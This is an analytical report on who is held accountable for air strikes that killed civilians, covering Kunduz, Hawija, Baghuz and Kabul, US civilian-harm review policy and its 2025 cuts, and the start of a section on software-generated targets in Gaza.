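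The case against Klein is therefore mostly that he was careless. One informant is thin evidence for the identity of dozens of people at night, though prosecutors reasonably accepted that he had no better source in the time he had. I find no equally good answer for the lack of a low pass to warn the crowd. The tankers were stuck, so if Klein's purpose was to stop them from reaching his base, he would have lost nothing by scattering the crowd and bombing the vehicles a few minutes later. A warning would have been a disadvantage only if he also wanted to kill the fighters.

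Abdul Hanan, an Afghan father who lost two sons in the strike, tried to force a prosecution. A court in Düsseldorf rejected his application in 2011, and the Federal Constitutional Court declined to intervene in 2015. He and a woman whose husband had died also sued the German state for damages. Courts in Bonn and Cologne dismissed the claims, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the dismissals in 2016. It held that German law on the liability of public officials does not apply to combat abroad, and that Klein had in any case not breached his duties, since he could not have recognised that civilians were present. In 2020 the Constitutional Court let the result stand but questioned the first holding, which would defeat a claim even if an officer had plainly been negligent.

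Germany's most senior soldier and the politician who had been defence minister at the time of the strike both left office in November 2009 over revelations that the ministry had held back reports of civilian deaths. The army dropped its disciplinary inquiry into Klein and later promoted him to general.

### What the European court required

Hanan then applied to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. He complained that Germany had failed in its duty to investigate the killing properly, which falls under the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. He did not ask the court to rule on the killing itself.

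In *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights first had to decide whether the Convention bound Germany over a strike in Afghanistan. It found that "special features" brought the case under the Convention, so Germany had to investigate the strike. Germany had kept exclusive jurisdiction over crimes by its soldiers, it had a duty to investigate under both the law of war and its own law, and the Afghan authorities were legally unable to open a case.

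The judges then examined whether the investigation was adequate, prompt, reasonably quick and independent, whether the victims' relatives could take part, and whether it was open to public scrutiny and challenge in court. They unanimously found no violation. The prosecutors had established the facts reliably enough to decide whether the use of force was lawful. It helped that the question was narrow, since they needed to know what Klein believed when he gave the order and did not need an exact death toll. The radio recordings and aircraft video from that night bore directly on what he believed.

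The duty is thus to investigate, and a state can meet it without convicting anybody. ECCHR's *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility* (2021), a statement by a Berlin legal organisation, called the outcome disappointing but welcomed the ruling that Germany had to investigate. Mehta (2021), in *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR*, likewise thought the finding of no violation was unconvincing but that the ruling on jurisdiction could matter in later cases. Relatives of people killed in a European state's air strike abroad may now be able to demand an investigation, but the Kunduz case suggests that they should not expect much more.

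### Hawija: how the estimate fell to zero

The most detailed account of the Hawija strike comes from an independent Dutch inquiry led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, which traced the target from its discovery to the attack (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2025). Islamic State had held the town since June 2014 and was using warehouses in its industrial zone to turn vehicles into armoured car bombs. Three residential neighbourhoods lay in a half circle around the site.

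American intelligence supplied the target. Analysts located the warehouses in December 2014, and a targeting cell at Langley air base in Virginia did much of the early work. Other specialists judged from the drive-through buildings that car bombs were made at the site. The CIA confirmed this using four human sources and noted "the potential for collateral damage based on the adjacent residential neighbourhood".

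It is unclear how closely anyone watched the people nearby. An American investigation after the strike counted 13 image scans of the target between December and April, and they showed activity inside the site only three times. The Sorgdrager commission could not find out how many hours of observation there had been, or whether analysts had looked at civilian life in the surrounding streets. The target papers for another car-bomb factory, six weeks later, recorded 23 hours of video.

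Langley first calculated that five 500-pound bombs would best destroy the site. The documents refer to restrictions, which implies that this plan produced a "high" result at level 5, the casualty analysis. The US casualty threshold for the operation was zero, and the Netherlands had set the same limit for its own forces. Staff at Central Command and at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar therefore changed the weapons. The new plan used one 500-pound bomb and five Small Diameter Bombs, lighter precision weapons that scatter fewer fragments. The estimate fell to one civilian by day (the site's guard) and none at night. The result was now "low", so the strike no longer needed approval from Washington.

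The estimate of zero depended on the zone being nearly empty after dark, and it was not. People lived as well as worked there, and refugees from other parts of Iraq had moved into business premises. A local businessman told the commission that he had lent a building to refugees, and named a wool factory and a car dealership close to the target where others could have stayed. Some refugees guarded the premises at night. Other warehouses stood 40 to 50 feet from the target, well inside the hazard area. If anyone was sleeping in them, the estimate was wrong even without counting the secondary explosion, which the method leaves out.

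### Who approved the strike

The target then passed through a series of approvals within a few days.

| Date in 2015 | Who | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 May | Coalition working group in Qatar | Passed the target on for further development |
| 29 May, 3 p.m. | Joint Target Coordination Board | Confirmed that it was a military target |
| 29 May, 6 p.m. | Lieutenant General James Terry, commander of the coalition task force | Approved the target and wanted it struck as soon as possible |
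| Unknown | Iraqi sector commander, then headquarters in Baghdad | Agreed to the attack |
| 31 May | Deputy commander of the air operations centre | Approved the target papers |
| 31 May | The task force's deputy commander for air | Gave final approval for a Dutch attack at night |
| By 31 May | Dutch officer with the national veto | Accepted the mission after changing its time |

The sequence was less thorough than it looks, because most of these people were assessing something other than the expected collateral damage. The coordination board checked that the site was military and served the campaign's aims. Its papers listed "warehouses east and west" as the only collateral concern and identified no legal or political ones. The Iraqi sector commander, Jumaa Inad, who later became defence minister, told the commission that he would have approved the attack even if he had foreseen the outcome.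 The commission found little documentation of the estimate and no sign that anybody in the chain reconsidered it once it had reached zero.

Terry approved the target a day before his staff finished the final proposal for the weapons and the collateral-damage estimate, though he may well have seen a draft. His staff expected the strike to "moderately degrade" Islamic State's ability to make car bombs for its offensive around Baiji, an oil-refining town to the west. Because the estimate was zero, there was almost nothing to weigh against that advantage.

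The Dutch disagreed about who had attended the first meeting. Their liaison officer and the two officers who held the veto each named somebody else. In October 2023, NL Times reported that one commanding officer, not two, had authorised the strike, which can be true of only one stage in this sequence.

### What the Dutch veto holder could see

Countries that lend aircraft to a coalition usually keep the right to refuse individual missions, exercised by an officer called the "red card holder". A refusal keeps that country's aircraft out of the mission but leaves the target on the coalition's list, so another member may still attack it. The veto therefore mainly keeps a country from breaking its own rules.

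Formally, the Dutch veto belonged to the commander of the detachment in Jordan, who had delegated it to two pilots at the operations centre in Qatar. They checked each mission against the law of war and Dutch rules, and could ask for changes. They could accept anything up to a "low" result at level 5, but had to consult their commander or The Hague before accepting anything higher. The commission found no record of a red card during an attack, but the Dutch did decline missions at the planning stage. One was a strike on a chlorine plant with a "high" estimate, which they refused after discussing it with The Hague.

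The Dutch received the request for Hawija because only they and the Americans had Small Diameter Bombs, and strikes in Syria had probably left the Americans short of them. The first plan set the attack for 9 p.m. The veto holders objected because people go outdoors at that hour to escape the heat, and worshippers might walk home from a mosque through the industrial zone. The American planner resisted at first, since the change meant rearranging a refuelling aircraft, but moved the attack to 11:58 p.m.

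This was a real use of the veto, and the commission considered it careful. It reduced the danger to people passing through the zone but did not protect those asleep in it. One of the veto holders believed there was no residential area within a few hundred metres.

They had little means of finding out. The CIA's remark about the neighbourhood was available only to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Dutch defence ministry first read it years later, in a version of the US investigation released under the Freedom of Information Act. The veto holders also had no lawyer or intelligence officer with them in Qatar. The Dutch legal adviser was in Jordan and moved to Qatar only after the strike. An intelligence specialist followed in 2016.

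Unlike the Netherlands, Denmark sent a veto holder, a lawyer and an intelligence officer from the start. A Danish official told the commission that when Denmark refused missions, it was usually because the intelligence officer had found the information too weak. The Dutch detachment commander in Jordan told the commission that if the Americans said a target was good enough, the Netherlands would carry out the attack.

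The defence minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, in answer to questions during its 2023–24 session that the red card holder's post was neither a legal position nor part of the rules of engagement. Since July 2020, holders have had clearer instructions to ask for information about the risk to civilians. These instructions are sensible, but holders can ask only about information that allies are willing to share.

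### The explosion

The two F-16s released their bombs shortly after midnight, 8 to 16 kilometres from the target. The heavy bomb failed to explode. The first small bomb hit an instant later and set off a blast larger than any the pilots had seen. The blast destroyed much of the industrial zone and damaged the neighbourhoods around it.

There was some reason to expect this. The site was a bomb factory, and the papers for the coordination board mentioned about six detections of homemade explosives, without quantities. Under US doctrine, the commander was also supposed to consider secondary explosions. According to documents that Airwars obtained in 2020, the Dutch veto holder knew before the attack that the damage could exceed the estimate.

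Central Command told the commission that Hawija was an outlier after decades of strikes on such factories in Afghanistan and Iraq, none of which had caused a blast this large. It had no information that so much explosive was there. Several Iraqis described tanker trucks arriving shortly before the strike, and one said he had reported a tanker to a joint operations room in Erbil, but the commission could not establish what the trucks carried.

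Central Command's argument is serious, because commanders have to learn from earlier strikes and most of those had gone as expected. It would be stronger if somebody had studied the earlier explosions systematically, but the commission found no such analysis on the Dutch side. In 2020 the Dutch defence minister told parliament that experts had separately assessed the risk of secondary explosions, using the estimated quantity of explosives. The commission found no trace of this assessment. The two veto holders wondered whether the minister meant them, and said they had made no such assessment.

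The commission concluded that the intelligence services had failed to notice a large quantity of explosives in a populated area, and that this failure led to at least 70 civilian deaths. *Committee Sorgdrager*, by the peace organisation PAX, puts the toll at 85 or more. The commission said both the Dutch and the Americans should have known that people lived in the industrial zone. It judged that the American commander had knowingly taken a risk by going ahead with limited intelligence and a neighbourhood close by, and that the Netherlands had also knowingly taken a risk in how it staffed the operations centre. Neither judgment is a finding that the strike was unlawful.

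### What the ministry told parliament

On 17 June 2015, two weeks after the strike, a US military database listed 70 people killed. Six days later, Dutch ministers told parliament they knew of no Dutch involvement in civilian casualties in Iraq. The public did not learn until 2019 that the Netherlands had carried out the attack.

Later statements described safeguards that had not existed. The ministry said that the veto holder had consulted a legal adviser, but the adviser had played no part. Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports the commission's finding that Jeanine Hennis, the minister at the time of the strike, wrongly told MPs that the pilot could have called off the attack. Pilots can sometimes do this when they support troops on the ground and can see the target area. The Hawija pilots were on a planned night mission and released their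 bombs from kilometres away. They could not see the warehouses in any detail, their target papers did not mention the neighbourhoods, and they relied entirely on decisions that others had already made.

These errors affected the ministry's reputation and also misled Parliament, which counted a lawyer and a pilot as separate checks on the estimate when in practice it relied on one officer with partial information.

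### The video that nobody had erased

On the morning after the strike, a Dutch F-16 flew over Hawija and filmed the damage. The commission began asking for the video in January 2021. Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026), an addendum to the original report, lists the answers the commission received. Officers at one air base denied that the flight had happened. A ministry list from October 2021 marked the images as present but classified. In November 2022 the ministry wrote that staff had considered the video irrelevant and recorded over it the next day.

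The video had been in the archives all along. By November 2024, two months before the commission published its report, a central military archive held a searchable copy, but nobody told the commission. In March 2025 the newspaper de Volkskrant quoted an anonymous official who did not believe the video was gone, and three days later the minister announced that it had been found at Leeuwarden air base.

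A second inquiry, under Harm Brouwer, looked into how this had happened. The defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told parliament in the Ministerie van Defensie's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026) that Brouwer had found misunderstandings, staff changes and poor archiving, but no evidence that anyone had hidden the video on purpose. Brouwer also thought the video had been of limited operational use, since American drone footage was sharper. But parts of the flyover video were in a compilation that Hennis and senior officials watched on 9 June 2015, and the Sorgdrager commission concluded that it must then have been clear to them that civilian deaths were extremely likely.

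The after-action report had a more direct effect on accountability. The detachment commander completes this form after each attack, and Dutch prosecutors use it to decide whether to open an inquiry. The commander at Hawija telephoned The Hague within hours to warn that civilians might have died, but he left the suspicion off the form because he thought it should contain only established facts. The Sorgdrager commission held that he should have included it, and prosecutors had trained commanders to do so. A separate panel of three outsiders cleared him in December 2025. It had read more than 500 such forms and found a suspicion of civilian deaths on only one.

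Both conclusions can be right. The commander followed the usual practice, and because of that practice prosecutors did not get the information the form was supposed to give them. They did examine the strike in 2017, using the target papers, the strike video and the American investigations, but they prosecuted nobody.

Other records were also unavailable. The ministry told the commission that the mission archive was at the Dutch institute for military history, whose director said it had never been there. A memory stick that supposedly contained part of the archive held only rows of digits. The commission itself, under its protocol, destroyed its approved interview reports four weeks after publication, so when it reopened the inquiry it had to work from its thematic analysis of them. Confidentiality may have made witnesses more candid, but nobody can now check what they said.

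### Apologies, projects and a lawsuit

The Dutch government maintains that the strike was lawful. It therefore considers itself "responsible" for the consequences but not liable for them, and has refused individual compensation. Under pressure from parliament, it spent about €4.5 million on rebuilding shops, electricity and water supplies in Hawija, completed in early 2023. Iraqis told the commission that this was very little compared with what was needed, and the mayor said that people were angry above all because the victims themselves had received nothing. PAX's *Ten years after Hawija* notes that in June 2024 the ministry also promised to look into medical help for injured children, but had reported no progress a year later.

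Brekelmans apologised in person in January 2026. According to Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* (2026), he called the strike "an error based on inaccurate intelligence". In a letter to parliament a month later, he announced further community projects and repeated that the attack was lawful. The strike could have been both an error and lawful if the mistake was honest and reasonable. It is harder to say whether the Netherlands could reasonably rely on intelligence it had no means of examining.

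A court could answer that question. Iraqis sued the Dutch state over Hawija in February 2022, and calls for military personnel to testify under oath continued in April 2025. In the Kunduz case, the German Federal Court of Justice excluded combat from liability. The outcome could differ if Dutch judges do not, but the claimants would still have to show that someone on the Dutch side had failed in a duty.

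### One decision-maker and many

Investigators of the Kunduz strike could put the decisive questions to one man. Klein had chosen the source, heard the pilots' doubts and refused the low pass, so investigators could test his belief against what he had seen and heard. He escaped conviction because of what he believed, which the recordings helped to establish.

Nobody at Hawija was in the same position. Terry had accepted his staff's estimate, the staff had relied on observation by analysts in Virginia, and the Dutch had relied on the Americans. Each could truthfully say that he had expected no civilian deaths and that someone else had supplied the estimate. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. US doctrine makes the commander answerable for the decision to strike, and the commission's criticism of him follows the same logic. But that doesn't settle who should have discovered that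 people were sleeping in the industrial zone.

Adding approvers would probably not have helped, since each would have received the same estimate of zero civilian casualties. A Danish-style intelligence officer might have asked how long anyone had watched the area at night, but might still not have learned how much explosive was in the warehouses. As far as the commission could establish, the Americans did not know either.

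## Baghuz 2019 and Kabul 2021: what the strike records showed

The Hawija target passed through seven stages of approval in a few days. For two later strikes, at Baghuz in eastern Syria in 2019 and in Kabul in 2021, US commanders used the rules for self-defence, which involve far fewer people. The commanders expected no civilian deaths in either strike. Both times, other people watching the area, or people who later reviewed the same video, found signs that the commanders were wrong.

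### Baghuz: the ground commander's decision

By March 2019 Islamic State had lost all its territory except a crowded camp beside the Euphrates at Baghuz, where fighters lived among women and children. On 18 March the group counter-attacked the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a US-backed, Kurdish-led militia. According to US Central Command, at about 10 a.m. the SDF reported they were in danger of being overrun and asked for an air strike.

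Task Force 9, a secret US special operations unit that ran ground operations in Syria, called in the strike. One of its officers watched video from the unit's drone, saw no civilians and gave the order. An F-15E dropped a bomb on a crowd near the river, and two more bombs then hit the survivors. Central Command first said that two of the three bombs weighed 2,000 pounds, but in November 2021 it corrected this and said all three weighed 500 pounds.

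For a planned strike, trained staff would have produced a collateral damage estimate, and the air operations centre in Qatar would have known about the strike in advance. For a self-defence strike, the ground force commander, who was in charge of US support to the SDF, had to establish only that the enemy was attacking or intended to attack, and could then approve the strike himself. The president had authorised defensive rules that also covered partner forces, so no American had to be in danger.

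Whether the SDF was still in urgent danger is disputed. *U.S. Covered Up Airstrike in Syria That Killed Scores of Civilians* (Tennant, 2021), an article in the conservative magazine The New American, relays a New York Times report that the SDF had beaten back the attack hours earlier.

### What people in Qatar saw

The Times investigation, published in November 2021, relied heavily on people who had seen the video or the messages from that day. GIJN's *How the NYT’s Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths* describes the series it belonged to, and Airwars has collected the investigation's main findings alongside the military's statements. Staff at the air operations centre were watching the camp through a different drone when the first bomb fell. "Who dropped that?" an analyst typed in a secure chat. Another answered, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." An initial damage assessment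 put the dead at about 70.

| | Central Command's account | Accounts from people who saw the other video or the chat log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cameras | The task force's drone had only a standard-definition camera, and no high-definition drone was in the area | A high-definition drone was sending live video to Qatar |
| Armed men | 16 fighters | Two or three men with rifles near the crowd |
| Fighting | The SDF were under fire | The men did not appear to be manoeuvring or attacking, and the chat log mentioned no active combat |
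| Civilians | The officer saw none | The log noted women and children |

These accounts conflict over the drone, but not over what the officer believed. He could honestly have seen no civilians on a poor picture while analysts in Qatar saw dozens on a better one. If so, the failure was that nobody told him what the analysts could see. An officer at the operations centre told the Times that the Air Force command there did not know the strike was coming, so its analysts had no reason to warn anyone.

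Central Command later said the bombs had killed 80 people. It counted 16 as fighters and four as civilians, and said it could not classify the other 60, partly because women and children in Islamic State sometimes took up arms. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, reported 160 civilian deaths in the camp, though it dated the bombing to 19 March.

### The disputed log entries

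The task force logged the strike as self-defence. When a strike has no worksheet or target folder, the log entry may be the main written justification for it, and the Times reported claims that some entries were false. Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer in Qatar, had ordered units to preserve the evidence from Baghuz and reported a possible war crime. He later told Senate committee staff that a unit had deliberately made false entries in strike logs. Other sources told the newspaper that task force personnel had added details to logs that would justify a strike, such as a man with a gun, but that were not visible in the video.

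The New American's *U.S. Covered Up Airstrike in Syria That Killed Scores of Civilians* also repeats the claim that the unit used self-defence to skip the normal approval process. The task force also assessed the civilian harm from its own strikes. If the claims are true, a reviewer who read only the log would have concluded that the strike was lawful, and the unit that wrote the log would have supplied much of the other evidence.

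The coalition also mishandled an outside report. In May 2019 it rejected a report from Airwars about civilian deaths at Baghuz on 18 March as "non-credible", saying it lacked enough detail about the time and place. Staff at the coalition's own operations centre had watched the strike in March and estimated 70 dead.

### What General Garrett concluded

Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a new review after the Times report. General Michael Garrett, the head of US Army Forces Command, led a team of 20 that examined 124 documents, 25 earlier reports and 29 hours of video. The Pentagon published only a two-page account of the review, U.S. Army Forces Command's *Executive Summary* (2022). It identifies the person who approved the strike only as the "GFC", or ground force commander.

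Garrett found that the commander had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the strike areas, and that he had relied, through no fault of his own, on data that was "not fully accurate". Garrett concluded that the commander had acted reasonably on what he knew, and so had not broken the rules of engagement or the law of war. He also judged the strikes proportional, which was easy to do, as at Hawija, because the expected number of civilian deaths was zero.

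He was more critical of what happened afterwards. Officers at several levels missed deadlines for both the first review of the allegation and the formal investigation. Nobody took the administrative steps to close the case, so it never appeared in the Pentagon's reports to Congress. The case was still open in May 2022, more than three years after the strike.

Garrett saw no evidence that anyone had done this to hide the strike, and he considered an August 2019 complaint to the Pentagon's inspector general unsubstantiated. He rejected the newspaper's allegations of concealment in general terms, but his public summary does not mention log entries or the high-definition drone, so readers can't tell how he resolved either dispute. He recommended better command relationships and shared awareness between organisations, which fits the idea that the two groups of observers were not connected.

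Eugene Tate, a former evaluator in the inspector general's office who had tried to investigate the strike, was unconvinced. "We believe there was no reporting," he told the Times, in remarks that Common Dreams (2022) reprinted. CIVIC (2022), which works to protect civilians in war, asked the Pentagon to publish the full review. Critics writing for Inkstick objected that the military's count reportedly assumed every adult man at the site was a fighter, armed or not. If it did, the count can't show how carefully anyone distinguished fighters from civilians.

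PBS reported that the Pentagon disciplined nobody, including the ground force commander. If Garrett's findings are sound, the decision not to discipline the commander follows from them. The lack of discipline is harder to defend for the officers responsible for the missed deadlines, because Garrett found that they broke the department's own rules.

### Kabul: eight hours of observation

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Over the next few days US forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks. Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul.

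On 29 August a US strike cell, a team that directs drone attacks, followed one such car with up to six drones. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, gave the timeline at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021).

| Local time | What the drones showed | What the strike cell made of it, or what emerged later |
| --- | --- | --- |
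| 8:52 a.m. | The Corolla stopped at a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K, and a man handed over a bag | The airport bomber had used a computer bag, so this one looked suspicious |
| 9:35 a.m. | Three men entered a second compound | It housed an office of Nutrition and Education International, Ahmadi's employer |
| 11:19 a.m. | The men unloaded bags and jugs | At about this time, the cell heard that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies in Kabul |
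| 2:00 to 3:47 p.m. | Men loaded the car at the aid group's compound | Analysts thought the load was explosives, but it was apparently water |
| 4:51 p.m. | The car backed into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, and a man walked up to it | Analysts took the man for an accomplice, but this was Ahmadi's home |
| 4:53 p.m. | A Hellfire missile hit the car | Analysts took the large fireball for exploding bombs, but a propane tank was the likeliest cause |

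The strike killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children. The cell had reported only two people there, both adult men. To protect bystanders, it had chosen a missile that would detonate inside the car and fired while the car was stationary.

The later observations that seemed to support the theory that Ahmadi was a bomber were not independent evidence. Analysts were suspicious of the jugs because they were already suspicious of the car. Airwars published excerpts from Central Command's investigation file, including an interview in which an official counted the "careful" way the men loaded the car as a reason to strike, although people also load water carefully.

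### Who approved the Kabul strike

McKenzie told reporters that the commander of the strike cell held target engagement authority. Accounts of the inspector general's briefing six weeks later differ. Roque's *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reported that Chris Donahue, the general commanding ground forces at the airport, had approved the launch. Lambert's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) attributed the decision to a strike cell commander who was on the ground in Kabul, although the cell was in Qatar.

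A later reconstruction by Geographical Imaginations (2023) reconciles most of this. In its account, the strike cell's commander in Qatar normally held the authority, but the ground force commander gave final authorisation for this strike. That would be consistent with self-defence, since Donahue's troops were the ones under threat. But the full investigation report is classified, so the public still has to infer who approved the strike, which is odd given that it was one of the most closely examined drone strikes of the war.

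McKenzie also said that he was "fully responsible" for the strike as the combatant commander. Nobody claimed that he had approved it or seen the video beforehand, so he could only have meant that he was responsible for what his command did.

### What the inspector general found

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, had 45 days to investigate. He interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who had taken part in the strike. In his summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), he concluded that the participants had genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat and had broken no law. He attributed the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes) and poor communication.

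Said thought that the intelligence was probably sound but that analysts had linked it to the wrong house and car. This fits poorly with McKenzie's insistence in September that the first compound was definitely an ISIS-K site. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports that the drone teams could add context for the strike cell only through a chat system. Said also found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch. He stressed that this was "100% not obvious" and that he had weeks to study the video, whereas the strike cell had hours.

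He recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better information sharing during a strike, and a review of how staff check for civilians. But he blamed no individual and left any discipline to the chain of command. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing the failure as "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved".

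### Should anyone have been disciplined?

Austin asked McKenzie and General Richard Clarke, the head of Special Operations Command, to review Said's report. They agreed with Said and recommended no discipline, and Austin accepted their recommendation in December (OPB, *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*, 2021). His spokesman, John Kirby, said that the strike had not resulted from negligence, misconduct or poor leadership.

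There is a good case for this outcome. The threat was real, since ISIS-K had killed 13 Americans three days before the strike and rockets hit the airport the day after it. If the cell had let a real car bomb go, it might have killed both soldiers and evacuees. The law judges commanders on what they knew, and Said found that they honestly believed they were preventing an attack. It would also be unfair to punish the person who gave the order for mistakes made by analysts, drone crews and the designers of the communications system. Such punishment might make the next commander hesitate when a threat is real.

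McKenzie himself weakened the argument about time pressure. He told reporters that this "was not a rushed strike", because the cell had watched the car for eight hours. A few minutes later, he said his forces had lacked the time to study the occupants' routines. Both statements can be partly true, since the car came closest to the airport only in the last minutes. But eight hours was long enough to ask one analyst to argue that Ahmadi was innocent, or to try to identify the building where he spent much of the day.

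Discipline does not require a crime either. After US forces bombed a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the military found 16 people at fault, including a two-star general. Their superiors suspended one officer from command and issued seven letters of reprimand, among other measures (Verdict, 2021). McKenzie was also a poor choice of reviewer because he had publicly accepted responsibility for the Kabul strike and was now advising on whether anyone under his command should be held accountable for it.

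Said warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from such an unusual case. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this, arguing that the strike raises doubts about the whole programme's methods. Airwars gives comparable examples from declassified files. In one, from December 2016, coalition forces watched a building in Raqqa for six hours, wrongly concluded that the people there carried weapons, and killed at least seven civilians.

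The decision not to prosecute anyone over the Kabul strike is therefore much easier to defend than the decision not to discipline anyone. Steven Kwon, the head of Ahmadi's aid group, called the lack of discipline "shocking" in a statement quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*. If the process failed, some officer was responsible for it, and the Pentagon never publicly named that officer.

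The first public statements caused further damage. On the day of the strike, U.S. Central Command (2021) announced that it had eliminated an imminent threat. McKenzie later said the command had acknowledged possible civilian deaths about six hours after the strike. On 1 September, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, still called the strike "righteous". According to Common Dreams, files that the Times obtained in January 2023 show that analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes and had assessed within three hours that at least three children were dead. Said's investigation found no intent to mislead, but the Pentagon took 19 days to admit the mistake, after journalists had traced Ahmadi's movements.

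### How the military reviews civilian harm

A US review of civilian harm usually starts with a short assessment of whether a reported incident is credible. A commander who needs more information can order a formal investigation, which the Army calls an AR 15-6 after the regulation that governs it. The Baghuz case had gone through both and was still left unresolved.

Austin responded in May 2022 with an order, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Timely and Thorough Assessments of Reported Civilian Harm Incidents* (2022). Commands had to meet their deadlines and document each step of a review. If a case stayed open too long, the next higher headquarters had to check that somebody was working on it. Reviewers had to assess whether it was "more likely than not" that an operation had caused civilian casualties, and whether anyone might have violated the law of war. If they had too little information,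 they were to lean towards investigating further. Under that rule, missing details in the Airwars report on Baghuz would have been a reason to look for more information.

"More likely than not" means a probability of just over half, far below the proof needed for a criminal conviction. The standard is used to decide whether the harm happened, not whether anyone was at fault. The military can therefore accept that it killed ten people, as it did in Kabul, without deciding that anyone should be held accountable.

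In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It created a centre of expertise on protecting civilians, put specialists in the commands, and called for common records and measures against confirmation bias. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes how planners were also to map where civilians were and analyse the risks to them in more depth before an attack. This part of the plan might have helped in Kabul, but only if it also applied to urgent strikes in self-defence.

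Instruction 3000.17, issued in December 2023, turned much of the plan into standing policy. It gave commands a common procedure for receiving reports of harm, including those from outsiders, and for assessing them by the same "more likely than not" test. Reviewers record what happened, what information they used and what they concluded, so that others can learn from the review.

Section 1057 of a 2017 defence law separately requires the Pentagon to report civilian casualties each year, with the date, place, type and estimated casualties of each operation. The report does not have to give the name or rank of the person who approved the strike, so the system as a whole is much better at counting civilian deaths than at identifying who accepted the risk to those civilians.

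### What the Pentagon has cut since 2025

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the programme in 2025. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported that senior officers had advised him to keep it. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, found that the Pentagon had cut key staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. An assistant may help a small staff get through a backlog, but faster paperwork would not have given the Baghuz reviewers the evidence they needed from a unit that had reason to withhold it.

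The administration also lowered the level of authority needed to approve lethal force and widened the categories of targets, according to Allam's sources, more than a dozen current and former national security officials. Both changes reduce the number of strikes that go to a senior official beforehand, while the cuts leave fewer people to examine strikes afterwards.

Some of the system survives because Congress wrote it into law. The Pentagon still publishes the annual report. According to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), it acknowledged in August 2026 that its operations had killed 153 civilians in 2025, a figure that leaves out its attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Congress also gave the civilian protection centre a legal basis in December 2022, so Hegseth can shrink it but needs new legislation to abolish it. Commanders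 can still order investigations, as they did after the 2026 strike at Minab, in Iran.

It is less certain how far Instruction 3000.17 still applies in practice. Such an instruction remains policy until the department cancels or replaces it, but its procedures depend on trained staff and usable records, and the department has cut both. In August 2026 Rose and Allam reported that criticism of civilian deaths might lead to a partial restoration of the programme. The following month, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, part of an international effort it had helped to found (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

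## Gaza since 2023: AI-generated targets and casualty limits set in advance

Israeli officers in Gaza often expected their strikes to kill civilians, whereas the commanders who approved the strikes at Hawija, Baghuz and Kabul expected to kill none. An order set in advance how many civilians the Israeli officers could put at risk in each strike. Software proposed many of the targets, and other software estimated how many civilians were nearby.

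The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters killed up to 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. More than 15,000 people died in Gaza during the first two months of Israel's response, according to the territory's health ministry, which doesn't separate civilians from fighters. Much of the evidence about how officers chose targets comes from soldiers who spoke anonymously to journalists, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject a good deal of it.

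### What each system produces

Before the war, Israeli analysts kept a "target bank", a database of people and places they had researched one at a time. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, reports that the air force used up much of the bank within days. The army then turned to software to find more targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, whereas the Gospel system produced 100 a day (quoted in a Washington Post investigation, December 2024).

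| System | What it examines | What it produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gospel (in Hebrew, Habsora) | Buildings, tunnels and other structures | Suggested places to attack |
| Lavender | People | A score for how likely each person is to be a militant, according to officers; a database of intelligence on militants, according to the army |
| Where's Daddy? | The phones of people already marked as targets | An alert when a target enters a particular place, often his family home |
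| Occupancy model | Phone signals in each district | An estimate of how many civilians remain in a building |

If Lavender gives a high score to the wrong man, the target is a civilian. An error in the occupancy model means that the officer judging proportionality weighs the wrong number of deaths, even if the target really is a Hamas commander.

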